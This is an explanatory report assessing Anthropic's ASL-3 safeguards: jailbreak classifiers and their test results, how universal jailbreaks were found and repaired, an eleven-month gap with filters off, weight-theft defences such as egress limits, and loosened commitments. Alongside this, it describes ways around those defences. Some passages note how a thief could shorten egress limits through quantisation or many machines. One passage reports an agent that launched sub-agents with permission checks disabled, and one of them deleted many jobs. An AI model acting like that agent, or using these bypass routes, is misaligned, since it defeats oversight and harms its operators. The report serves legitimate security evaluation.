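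A small trial gives better evidence. Anthropic recruited 24 people with a scientific background but no experience in biology, and gave them up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight could only search the internet, eight had an unrestricted model, and eight had a guarded model and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The group with the unrestricted model did significantly better than both other groups. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the group with internet search, even though Anthropic had given that jailbreak group an extra day to make up for technical problems.

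The trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested only one jailbreak, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade a model's answers as much.

### Tests of the released version

None of the challenge participants attacked the classifiers that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had set a lower target for how many harmless requests they could block, both of which could make them easier to beat. They also covered only biology at first, while the challenge was about chemistry, and some questions are much easier to jailbreak than others.

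Anthropic therefore ran automated tests on the version it planned to release. In most of these tests, it counted the classifiers as successful if they blocked either the question or the model's answer.

| Test set | Blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, a public test of virology knowledge | 72.3% |
| Questions from Anthropic's own trial on planning a biological attack | 100% |
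| About 10,000 versions of 25 harmful biology questions, disguised with known jailbreaks | 99.7% |
| Effective attacks that bounty testers had used on an early classifier | 98.3% |

The two lowest figures are the least worrying because they come from public tests that exclude the most dangerous material by design. A classifier that blocked every question in those tests would also block a good deal of legitimate virology. Anthropic's own questions are closer to the real threat, and the classifiers caught all of them, though Anthropic did not publish how many there were.

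The older system missed 6.9% of the bounty testers' attacks, while the new one missed 1.7%. This is good evidence that the smaller classifiers were no weaker, at least against attacks Anthropic had already seen. Real attackers will try new methods, and human testers found several that worked before the launch. Most of these methods produced poor answers, but some did not. Anthropic reported that it had an effective fix for each.

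### Repairing the filters

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so its case depends heavily on how quickly it can respond to them. To test this, Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red-teaming programme and split them by date into two halves. The researchers used a language model to write many variations on the attacks in the earlier half, then trained a classifier on these variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%.

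Splitting the prompts by date was a good choice because it simulates the position of a defender who has seen only past attacks. But both halves came from the same programme, and probably from many of the same people, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than an outsider's attacks would.

Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but Anthropic expected that putting it into service could take days. Retraining also increased the share of questions the classifier wrongly blocked on a set of difficult biology questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought it could correct this with more examples of harmless advanced biology, but that attacks exploiting a basic weakness in the design might take weeks or months to fix. It later made a repair of this second kind when it switched to a classifier that checks questions and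 answers together.

### One day in five to ten

Anthropic's one checkable forecast was that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less". A jailbreak counted as publicly known if an ordinary internet search would find it.

Anthropic published no calculation for this forecast, but a simple one shows what it depends on. Suppose that public jailbreaks appear at regular intervals and that Anthropic repairs each before the next appears. Then:

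share of days with a working public jailbreak = days to repair ÷ days between discoveries

The figures in this table are invented:

| Days between discoveries | Days to repair | Share of days with a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | 10% |
| 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 30 | 15 | 50% |
| 120 | 15 | 12.5% |

If a new jailbreak appears every month, Anthropic has to finish each repair within three to six days to stay in its forecast range. If one appears only every four months, each repair can take two weeks or more. Two-week repairs would therefore put the company outside its range if attackers began finding jailbreaks monthly.

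What the forecast implies about risk also depends on Anthropic's assumption that an attacker needs steady help. In a 60-day project, a jailbreak that works on 10% of days gives the attacker six days of access. That would be very frustrating for someone who runs into a new laboratory problem every week, but someone who saves up questions, or gets a complete plan on one of those six days and then works alone, would lose much less. Anthropic admitted it could not be confident how likely this was. It provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis and said, with less certainty, that its safeguards probably reduced the risk from them too.

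The forecast does not cover private jailbreaks. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to find one well before the many other people looking, or to buy one from a seller who had avoided everyone with an interest in reporting it. Its bounty programme paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for jailbreaks, partly to make reporting them more attractive than selling them.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) returned to the forecast. The company knew of no public universal jailbreak since May 2025. The firms it pays to search private forums had found none either, though it could not tell whether none existed or the searchers had not reached the right places. It had raised the programme's top reward to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were taking part.

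Bounty hunters and outside testers had privately reported jailbreaks, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, but they "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic did not publish the repair times. So the forecast held up because, as far as Anthropic could tell, no working universal jailbreak became public, and fast repair contributed little.

### What outside testers found

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers two years of work on more than 30 advanced AI systems. The institute, which has no product to sell, found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

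The institute also found that some systems had become much harder to break. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, measuring how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The older one took 10 minutes, because the expert could use a publicly known weakness. The newer one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. The institute expected a novice to need far longer.

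The institute did not name the two systems, so Anthropic cannot claim the improvement as its own. It did list Anthropic's classifiers among the extra layers of protection that came before the improvement, along with new training methods at OpenAI. It also found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack, with capability accounting for about 10% of the variation in robustness in data from a public competition. The institute attributed most of the difference to how much effort a company had put into its defences.

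*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, gave a similar comparison between subjects. Biological misuse took about five hours to unlock, while other harmful content took about 10 minutes. Developers have concentrated their defences on biology, where Anthropic's standard first applied them.

The UK AI Security Institute reported that its universal jailbreaks extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would give it. This finding is less favourable to Anthropic than the institute's others, because Anthropic had argued that most jailbreaks seriously damage the model's answers. Both claims can be true if full-time experts find jailbreaks that do less damage than the ones bounty hunters find, but in that case the damage offers little protection against the best attackers. The institute also cautioned that its 40-fold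 comparison measured whether the model complied, not whether a novice could have used the answer.

The seven hours and the 50 hours from the public challenge are hard to compare because the testers had different skills, attacked different systems and had to meet different standards. Both figures also measure human labour, which automation can replace. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government testers found several universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's defences. They also built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak until it was effective and universal. Anthropic used the results to strengthen its filters.

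By 2026 the defences had improved again. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, counted it as progress that testing of Anthropic's method had, for the first time, found no universal jailbreaks. Anthropic ran that test itself, with paid participants. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Zvi (2026) reviewed the company's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the British institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than all of Anthropic's other channels. He doubted that even the institute was close to the limit of what attackers could do. A bounty programme that finds nothing is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, particularly when a small government team keeps finding jailbreaks.

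### Eleven months without filters

The largest known failure was a gap in coverage rather than a jailbreak. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards, until April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 risk report.

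The cause was a software setting meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted Anthropic. Outside vendors had hired the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that would have stopped even the least capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of these vendors.

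After discovering the gap, Anthropic had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of these, and most of the rest came from authorised red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

The gap seems to have harmed nobody, but it still counts against Anthropic's claim to have met the standard. The criterion on trusted users allowed Anthropic to give people a less restricted model only if other controls provided equal assurance. It had no such controls here, and for most of the period it did not know it needed them. Anthropic later raised its assessment of the weapons risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and said that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely. In a second incident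 on the same platforms, a few contractors obtained an access key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks without blocking classifiers for biology.

Because of this, if Zvi heard that someone had beaten the classifiers, he would suspect that the person had found a route without any rather than a clever jailbreak. Anthropic also creates such routes deliberately, by exempting some users from the classifiers. In February 2026, it reported that one large life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and that a few hundred other people had them, in addition to US government users with security clearances. Since November 2025, it has exempted individual employees of large organisations who need it, rather than the whole organisation.

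### Is ten hours' work an obstacle?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, accepted that Anthropic might have met its ASL-3 commitments but doubted that meeting them achieved much. In early 2026 he estimated that people could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of effort. Anyone serious about building a biological weapon will spend months on it, so ten hours is a minor inconvenience. He thought it at least 75% likely that having to jailbreak a model would remain a moderate obstacle at best.

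His arithmetic appears sound. Even the 50-hour average from the public challenge is little more than a week of full-time work, and Anthropic expected a weapons project to take weeks or months.

Habryka's evidence was less solid. The attack he cited had produced information about a chemical weapon, and Anthropic's filters did not cover chemical weapons at the time. One of the people behind that attack replied that they had since bypassed the biology filters too, after about 40 hours of work. They reported the weakness, and Anthropic fixed it. That is four times Habryka's figure, but still short compared with a weapons project.

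A better reply is that hours are the wrong measure, because most would-be attackers lack the necessary skill and another week of trying may not help. In the public challenge, 335 of the 339 people who had beaten the first question never finished. A novice also cannot easily tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake. Anthropic roughly aimed to make jailbreaks rare enough that novices could not simply copy one, and on the public evidence it succeeded.

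That reply works only while novices are the main concern. In a September 2026 report quoted by the radio station WDBO, Anthropic said that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, so it had aimed their safeguards mostly at novices. It could no longer say this with certainty about its newest models. Ten or even 50 hours of work would do little to deter people who have advanced training in biology or the money to hire someone good at jailbreaks.

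Habryka's critics also argued that somebody who has to send hundreds of failed requests to find a jailbreak gives the company hundreds of chances to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic said it planned to make universal jailbreaks harder to find, detect the ones that people do find, and use them to improve the defences. It called reviewing conversations afterwards with slower, more powerful classifiers "an important backstop". But by February 2026, Anthropic had given this review a lower priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. It still had the bounty programme and the searches of forums and black markets, but neither is likely to catch an attacker who works alone and tells nobody.

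The disagreement also depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic designed its defences to stop people who need dozens of good answers. Zvi suggested that some attackers may be stuck on only one or two problems, so a single conversation could be enough. Those attackers would not need a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic never interpreted the ASL-3 standard as requiring strong protection against narrower jailbreaks.

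## What security was built to stop the theft of model weights?

The classifiers can't stop anyone who has stolen the model weights, so Anthropic also had to meet the ASL-3 Security Standard.

In May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls, most of which careful companies already use. The only one it called "more unique, experimental" limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Nearly all the evidence about these controls comes from Anthropic.

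### From a stolen laptop to the weights

Anthropic began by working out how a theft would happen. The attacker needs a way in, such as an infected laptop. That rarely gives direct access to the weights, so the attacker has to gain more privileges or move to more sensitive systems, and then get a very large file out before being stopped. Anthropic sorted the possible attacks into six paths. For some controls, it said which path they address. The other pairings below are inferred from how the controls work.

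| Attack path | Example | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Employee devices | Malware, phishing, a stolen phone | Software allowlisting, physical security keys |
| Supply chain | Tampering with a software library or development tool | Reviewed and signed code changes, checks on outside software |
| Physical attack | Breaking into an office or coercing an employee | Layered office security, guest management |
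| Cloud systems | Exploiting a badly configured server | Configuration standards, separated networks |
| Privilege escalation | Turning limited access into access to the weights | Two-party authorisation |
| Exfiltration | Copying the weights to an outside machine | Egress bandwidth controls |

Software allowlisting lets an employee's computer run only the programs the company has approved. If someone opens an infected attachment, the malware doesn't start, even if it is new malware of the kind that ordinary antivirus software often misses. Anthropic claimed only that allowlisting, together with its detection software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A skilled attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as the web browser.

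Two-party authorisation protects the weights even if an attacker takes over an employee's account. To access the weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person to approve each request. The permission expires automatically. A stolen account therefore has no access to the weights most of the time, and the attacker has to deceive or recruit someone else to get it. This also makes monitoring easier, since only a few people have access at any moment and each has a recorded reason.

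The weak point is the person who approves requests, because people who almost never see a bad request tend to stop looking carefully. Anthropic has not published how often approvers refuse a request. In February 2026, it reported that in a different setting, employees who checked commands proposed by its coding agent had become less cautious because hardly any of the commands were malicious.

An attacker who can't reach the weights directly might alter the software that handles them. For code repositories that contain weights or security systems, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes and makes a particular team responsible for each critical part. Engineers also have to sign every change cryptographically. The signature shows that the change came from the holder of a certain key and hasn't been altered since, but not that the change is safe, so the control still depends on good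 reviewers.

In May 2025, Anthropic was using Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. Zvi inferred from the August 2026 risk report that humans no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. His inference is about internal code in general, and humans may pay more attention to the code closest to the weights.

### Limiting how fast data can leave

Most valuable secrets are small. A thief can copy a password or a customer list in a second, but Anthropic's model weights take up several terabytes. Egress bandwidth controls, which limit outgoing traffic, use that size against the thief:

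time to copy the weights = size of the file ÷ permitted rate

Anthropic's real limits are not public, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the network can carry 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| Full network speed | About 27 minutes |
| 200 gigabytes a day | 10 days |
| 20 gigabytes a day | 100 days |

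Without a cap on outgoing data, a thief could copy the whole file before a security analyst finished reading the first alert. With a cap of 20 gigabytes a day, a team that took three days to notice the theft would lose 60 gigabytes, which is 3% of the file and wouldn't run as a model. The cap only helps if someone is monitoring for theft, because a thief who went unnoticed for 100 days would still get the whole file.

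The thief can also shorten the wait by storing each number in the model with 4 bits instead of 16. This loses some quality but cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and the time from 100 days to 25. If the limit applied to each machine separately, a thief who controlled 50 machines could copy out the full file in two days. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the secure systems by all routes.

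Limits on outgoing data are hardest to apply to the machines that serve customers, because those machines have to send data out all day. If Claude's users received 100 billion tokens a day, at roughly 4 bytes each, about 400 gigabytes would leave legitimately. A total cap of 20 gigabytes would shut down the product, and the 2-terabyte file is only as large as five days of ordinary answers. Anthropic would need to separate answers from other traffic or reliably detect weights disguised as answers. Network limits also wouldn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of a data centre.

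In May 2025, Anthropic described its controls as "preliminary". It expected the limits to become low enough over time that even an attacker who had otherwise thoroughly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out undetected. This implies that the limits were not yet that low when Anthropic activated ASL-3.

Anthropic reported that limiting outgoing data had one immediate benefit. Its staff first had to find out what was leaving and why, which made them better at detecting and responding to attacks. Anthropic also saw the limits as preparation in case it eventually had to keep the weights on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet.

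### How much of it was new?

In October 2024, seven months before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic published a non-binding list of the security measures it planned. The list included allowlisting on every employee device, multi-party authorisation for access to weights, mandatory code review, and records of where each piece of software came from. It also included planting fake model weights to trap intruders and sweeping offices for surveillance equipment. Anthropic said that many of the measures were in place by then. It had discussed two-party control in a post in July 2023, two months before it published its first RSP.

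Of the four security controls that Anthropic emphasised in May 2025, only egress limits were missing from its public plan. This fits Anthropic's description of the other three as established good practice.

The figure of 100 controls is less informative. Anthropic called the controls "new" in its detailed report, but in its shorter announcement it said only that its approach "involves more than 100 different security controls". Since many of the planned measures were in place by October 2024, "new" probably means new since the ASL-2 Standard. A control can also be anything from a rule about office guests to a redesign of the network, so the total is a poor measure of how much work Anthropic did.

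The standard directed Anthropic to follow existing guidance, and most of the attackers it covers use familiar methods, so familiar controls are not a sign of weak security. Applying ordinary measures everywhere would probably stop more of these attackers than building an ingenious new control and leaving gaps elsewhere.

### Staffing, certificates and audits

In May 2025, Anthropic said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% it had expected to need, and that this fulfilled its commitment. The figure includes "security-adjacent" roles, which Anthropic did not define, so a slightly stricter count could have put it below 5%. Still, it is one of the few numbers Anthropic has published about its security, and maintaining that share of a fast-growing workforce requires steady hiring.

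Anthropic also listed four outside certifications and attestations:

- SOC 2 Type 2, in which an independent auditor tests whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of time
- ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security
- ISO 42001, a similar standard for managing AI systems
- CSA STAR Level 2, an outside assessment designed for cloud services

None of these four security certificates tests whether a criminal gang could steal the weights of a frontier model, and many ordinary software firms have the same ones. They are still worth having, and a company with careless security would struggle to get them.

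The Security Standard called for plans to check the security controls. Anthropic expected these plans to include independent checks of its threat model, an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they worked, and regular test attacks by well-known experts. By May 2025, outside auditors had reviewed Anthropic's initial design for the ASL-3 controls and made what the company called important suggestions. Anthropic did not name the auditors or publish their findings, and a design review can't establish that the finished controls work. The company also paid people to simulate attacks.

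The first item on Anthropic's list of remaining work was "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". An exception lets a person or a system avoid a rule, often for a good practical reason. Anthropic did not say how many exceptions it had or what they covered. A thief needs only one exception, much as a single setting was enough to switch off the classifiers for contractors.

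### Trusting other companies' data centres

Anthropic also offers Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depends partly on theirs. Anthropic said in 2025 that these partners must have controls equivalent to its own, including multi-party code review, protection against insiders, and logs of who has had access.

Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably not meeting its security commitments on these platforms. Jason Clinton, who works on security at Anthropic, replied that the ASL-3 protections cover all of the company's cloud environments, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Habryka remained sceptical "given just your word", though he accepted that publishing more detail could help attackers. The two sides also disagreed about whether a cloud company's staff were among the attackers the standard covers.

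Neither of them could settle the factual question in public, because nobody outside Anthropic can legally try to steal the weights without its permission, and the people who have permission report to the company. Outsiders can verify that Anthropic holds certain certificates and check its descriptions for consistency over time, but not how low the egress limits are, how many exceptions remain, or what the simulated attacks achieved.

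Known incidents provide a little more evidence. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, the contractors who obtained a key to Claude Mythos Preview could send the model requests but did not reach its weights. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the breach had gone unnoticed for two weeks, and an egress limit gives little protection over that long a period.

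### Karnofsky's mixed verdict

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has criticized these priorities. He helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy. When that version came out in February 2026, he wrote in a personal capacity that the policy's effect on security had been a mixture of success and failure.

He thought the ASL-3 requirement had led Anthropic to build up its security capacity more aggressively, and that this was good. But much of the effort went into a few measures that seemed especially important or promising for protecting weights, above all the egress limits. He considered those limits a reasonable bet, though he allowed that others might disagree. He worried that they had drawn attention away from the many small, unglamorous improvements that make a company harder to attack in general and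 protect much more than the weights.

Karnofsky also doubted that weight theft was the best security problem to put first. He had emphasised it in the past and still thought it extremely important, but he had come to appreciate how hard it is to protect weights from the strongest attackers. He also thought Anthropic probably met the ASL-3 standard, on the narrower reading that leaves out sophisticated insiders, even without the egress limits, which were the one unusual control it built.

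Karnofsky had argued for a less rigid policy for about a year, so he had some reason to stress the old policy's side effects. But he was also defending the company's record, which would have been easier if he had presented the egress limits as a clear success. His account is also technically plausible. A limit on outgoing data helps late in an attack, after earlier defences have failed, and it wouldn't stop an intruder from sabotaging a model or reading private data.

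### The controls in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed ten notable controls on weights. The list still included egress limits, two-party approval and allowlisting, and several of the other controls make stolen credentials less useful. Employees' hardware keys work only with the real site, so an attacker can't get in by collecting an employee's details on a fake login page. If the attacker steals a valid login token some other way, the systems that hold weights still reject any device Anthropic hasn't approved, and sensitive operations fail if they come from outside an approved network location. Privileged cloud accounts also have to log in again every hour. An intruder who gets past these controls still can't simply copy the weights into their own storage account, because the cloud system blocks writing them outside Anthropic's perimeter.

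Anthropic now claimed that the egress limits make a large theft "more time-consuming and detectable", a more modest claim than the goal it had set in 2025. It also said that defending against sophisticated insiders and the most capable states would take more investment than it had yet made.

The August 2026 risk report listed the same ten controls, as ai.rud.is noted. Anthropic attached caveats to six of them but removed those caveats from the public version without saying which six. Anthropic added that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers it leaves out of scope. Zvi complained that weight security was "still stuck at ASL-3", although Anthropic's models had become far more capable since it first applied that standard.

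Anthropic expects protecting model weights to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to look for weaknesses, and attackers' skills are improving faster than defences. Theft also becomes more attractive as Anthropic checks its customers more closely and makes its models harder to imitate, because stealing the weights becomes a relatively easier way to get a Claude without safeguards.

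In its current plans, Anthropic puts more weight on ordinary security. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, includes completing a "strong majority" of a long list of security improvements by July 2027 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic reasons that security depends on the weakest link. In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platforms, because it is building more of its own facilities. These goals address a route to theft that egress limits do not block.

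Anthropic has also delayed research on isolated networks so that the same staff could work on general security improvements. *Previous goals* (2026), its archive of old targets, records that in May 2026 the company postponed the first phase of a study of air-gapped working from May to September. It expected the general improvements to do more for safety, and at that point it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

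By October, Anthropic had built prototype isolated environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, but without the corresponding physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A companion project protects against tampering rather than theft by checking that an answer came from a particular set of weights. Its prototype runs on real traffic, and related work to sign internal traffic has caught one harmless fault so far.

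Another goal, due in January 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from the August report that shows why such records are needed. An employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't logging gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletion, and an agent that had quietly copied files instead would have been harder to notice. Anthropic believes the incident was an honest mistake but has no record to confirm that. It has since added controls that would very likely block the same shortcut, though its monitoring still doesn't cover everything that happens on such clusters.

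Anthropic has promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but because attackers will adapt, it has not promised any particular level of effectiveness against them in the future. That is realistic, but it means Anthropic could keep all its current controls and still stop being "highly protected" as attackers improve.

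## Was the ASL-3 requirement lowered before it was met?

Anthropic loosened parts of the ASL-3 requirement twice before it applied the standard in May 2025. In October 2024 it rewrote both the security and deployment requirements in a new version of its policy. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security requirement again. The wording of the deployment requirement did not change between October 2024 and May 2025. The case that Anthropic lowered the requirement is therefore much stronger for security, where it depends largely on what Anthropic meant by an "insider".

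### Three versions of ASL-3

In 2023, Anthropic described ASL-3 mostly as a list of things it would do. In October 2024, it replaced much of that list with results it had to achieve, a change it called "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused".

| Part of the standard | September 2023 | October 2024 | 14 May 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment: what testing must show | World-class experts fail to get help that significantly enables catastrophic misuse | Realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get help that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe | No change | Looser |
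| Deployment: amount of testing | Expected to be at least many dozens of expert hours per topic | No set amount | No change | Looser |
| Deployment: subjects | At least CBRN weapons and cyberattacks | CBRN weapons | No change | Looser |
| Deployment: repairing jailbreaks | Promptly, for example in half the time a catastrophe would realistically take | Promptly enough that attackers gain no meaningful help | No change | Similar, without the example |
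| Deployment: threats and evidence | No requirement to set these out in advance | Anthropic maps the threats and specifies in advance what evidence would show success | No change | Tighter |
| Deployment: use inside Anthropic | Automated detection and at least 30 days of logs | Access controls and monitoring | No change | Looser |
| Security: states | Cannot steal the weights "without significant expense" | Covers broad campaigns, but not states that target Anthropic | No change | Looser |
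| Security: other outside attackers | Unlikely to succeed, apart from about ten very strong groups | "Highly protected" against a list of groups, with a similar exception | No change | Clearer |
| Security: insiders | A stronger insider-threat programme, with no stated limits | Covers most insider risk, except from highly sophisticated insiders working for a state | Covers only insiders without access to systems that process weights | Clearer in 2024, looser in 2025 |
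| Security: methods | A list of controls | Required results, with a separate non-binding list of controls | No change | Looser, but easier to adapt |
| Security: timing | Before training an ASL-3 model | Once Anthropic cannot rule out that a model needs it, with equally good stopgaps allowed | No change | Looser |

### The deployment wording

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to deploy an ASL-3 model until "thorough red-teaming finds no risk of catastrophe". World-class experts would attack the system, and it would pass only if they got nothing from it that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this with a requirement that attackers with realistic resources be highly unlikely to get dangerous answers consistently, which meant the safeguards could let some through.

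This matters because skilled testers keep finding universal jailbreaks. On a strict reading of the 2023 wording, a single one found by a leading expert could have blocked the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had some leeway even then, because it judged the testers' results partly by how often they got useful answers. The 2024 wording clearly allows a rare success, which the 2023 wording might also have allowed.

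The 2023 version was also broader, requiring testers to look at cyberattacks as well as weapons. In October 2024, Anthropic moved cyberattacks to a list of abilities to keep investigating, with no threshold and no required safeguards. It thought stronger protections might prove unnecessary, for example because the same abilities can help defenders.

Under the 2023 wording, automated detection also had to cover Anthropic's internal use of its models, including research and development. That would apparently have prevented contractors from rating and testing models with the filters off, as they did for eleven months. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic could rely on other controls for such uses, but it turned out not to have adequate ones.

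Parts of the rewritten requirement were stricter. Anthropic now had to work out how an attacker could misuse the system and say in advance what evidence would show that the safeguards were working. This improves on a single round of expert testing, which can miss weaknesses that appear later.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who compares AI companies' safety commitments, judged the new deployment standard weaker in his review *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He wrote that "the changes don't feel huge", but that the new standard did not feel very meaningful. Although he accepted that the exact safeguards are hard to choose in advance, he objected that vaguer requirements make the decision procedure much more important, and that Anthropic's procedure amounted to little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. He thought a more ambitious policy would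 include strong outside auditing.

The timing is partly in Anthropic's favour. It settled the deployment wording seven months before it had to meet the requirement, and it did not change the wording as the launch approached. But it was already designing the safeguards when it rewrote the requirement. The plans it published in October 2024 describe filters on both questions and answers, with a score that changes as the model writes each token, which is very close to the system it presented in January 2025. The people who chose the phrase "highly unlikely" therefore had a fair idea of what the company would build.

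Anthropic lowered the written deployment requirement in 2024 and kept it at that level until it applied the standard. There is no sign that it weakened the wording at the last minute to fit disappointing results, but it still had a lot of freedom in how it interpreted that wording.

### The promise to define ASL-4 first

In 2023, Anthropic committed to define ASL-4 capabilities, and the tests that would give early warning of them, before it trained its first ASL-3 model. This was meant to ensure that it always had rules for its next model. On 31 March 2025, less than eight weeks before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also withdrew the commitment to define the tests. It argued that dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels, so the commitment would add needless complexity. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards.

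On the day of the launch, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated". A member of Anthropic's staff later called the charge false, pointing out that the current policy specified two ASL-4 thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before releasing it.

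The staff member's reply is only partly right. Anthropic had defined CBRN-4, an ASL-4 threshold that concerns substantial help to a state's weapons programme. But a model that reached AI R&D-4, the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job, needed only ASL-3 security, plus a written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. AI R&D-5 was the research threshold that required ASL-4 security. Obsolete also noted that the 2023 promise covered detailed warning tests, which the 2025 policy did not contain. Anthropic ran tests before the launch, but it had promised to define them before training.

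Dropping this promise did not weaken ASL-3 itself. The change was fairly small, but it came shortly before the promise would have mattered.

### Security in the 2024 rewrite

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped a promise from its security standard to make stealing its model weights expensive even for a state that specifically targeted them. This loosened the standard, because some protection against such a state is more than none. Stein-Perlman judged that the standard had not become weaker and that both versions were quite vague. He was right about the vagueness, since Anthropic never said how much expense would count as "significant".

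Anthropic said it left these attackers out because further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is a good reason for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can guide an undergraduate. It is a weaker reason for a model that can do AI research, because a rival government might want such a model very much.

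Anthropic also stopped committing to particular controls. In 2023, for example, it had said that staff should access model weights through managed interfaces instead of downloading them. It had also promised to publish a fuller list of controls after RAND, an American research institute, released a report on protecting the weights. The report came out in May 2024, but Stein-Perlman found that Anthropic never published the list, and the plan it published that October was non-binding.

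Stein-Perlman at first criticised the loss of specific commitments, then changed his mind. He concluded that nobody knows in advance which controls will work best, so committing a company to a particular set would waste resources.

Anthropic already met the new standard's staffing figure, 5 to 10% of employees, when it wrote the standard. Stein-Perlman noted that the company had reported about 8% in May 2024. The 5.2% it reported a year later was a decrease, unless it had changed how it counted "security-adjacent" staff.

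Anthropic also raised one of the thresholds for ASL-3. In 2023, a model required ASL-3 if it passed half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. From October 2024, passing such tasks led only to further testing, though Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model passed them. Anthropic had concluded that the abilities in the 2023 threshold did not justify ASL-3. A new threshold, for AI research ability, did require ASL-3 security, but it was much higher.

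### The insider change of May 2025

Insiders are difficult to protect against because they need some access to do their jobs. In October 2024, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 divided insiders into "basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" insiders, who have lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. From 14 May 2025, the standard covered only basic insiders.

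The term "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by a person's access, not their skill. It covers a junior engineer who can request temporary access to a system that handles the model weights, but not a skilled hacker in the accounts department who can't, and who therefore counts as a basic insider. By excluding sophisticated insiders, the standard left out the employees with the best opportunity to steal the weights.

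Anthropic called this a "minor revision" and gave a reason for each of the two thresholds that required ASL-3 security. For weapons, it was worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. It thought the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the weights did not significantly change this risk. For automated AI research, it was mainly worried about a model sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

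The argument about weapons is fairly convincing. If someone posts a working jailbreak online, any user can copy it, while an employee who steals the weights still needs a way to run them and a reason to share them. The argument about AI research is weaker because it largely leaves out the danger that a less careful developer could steal a powerful research tool.

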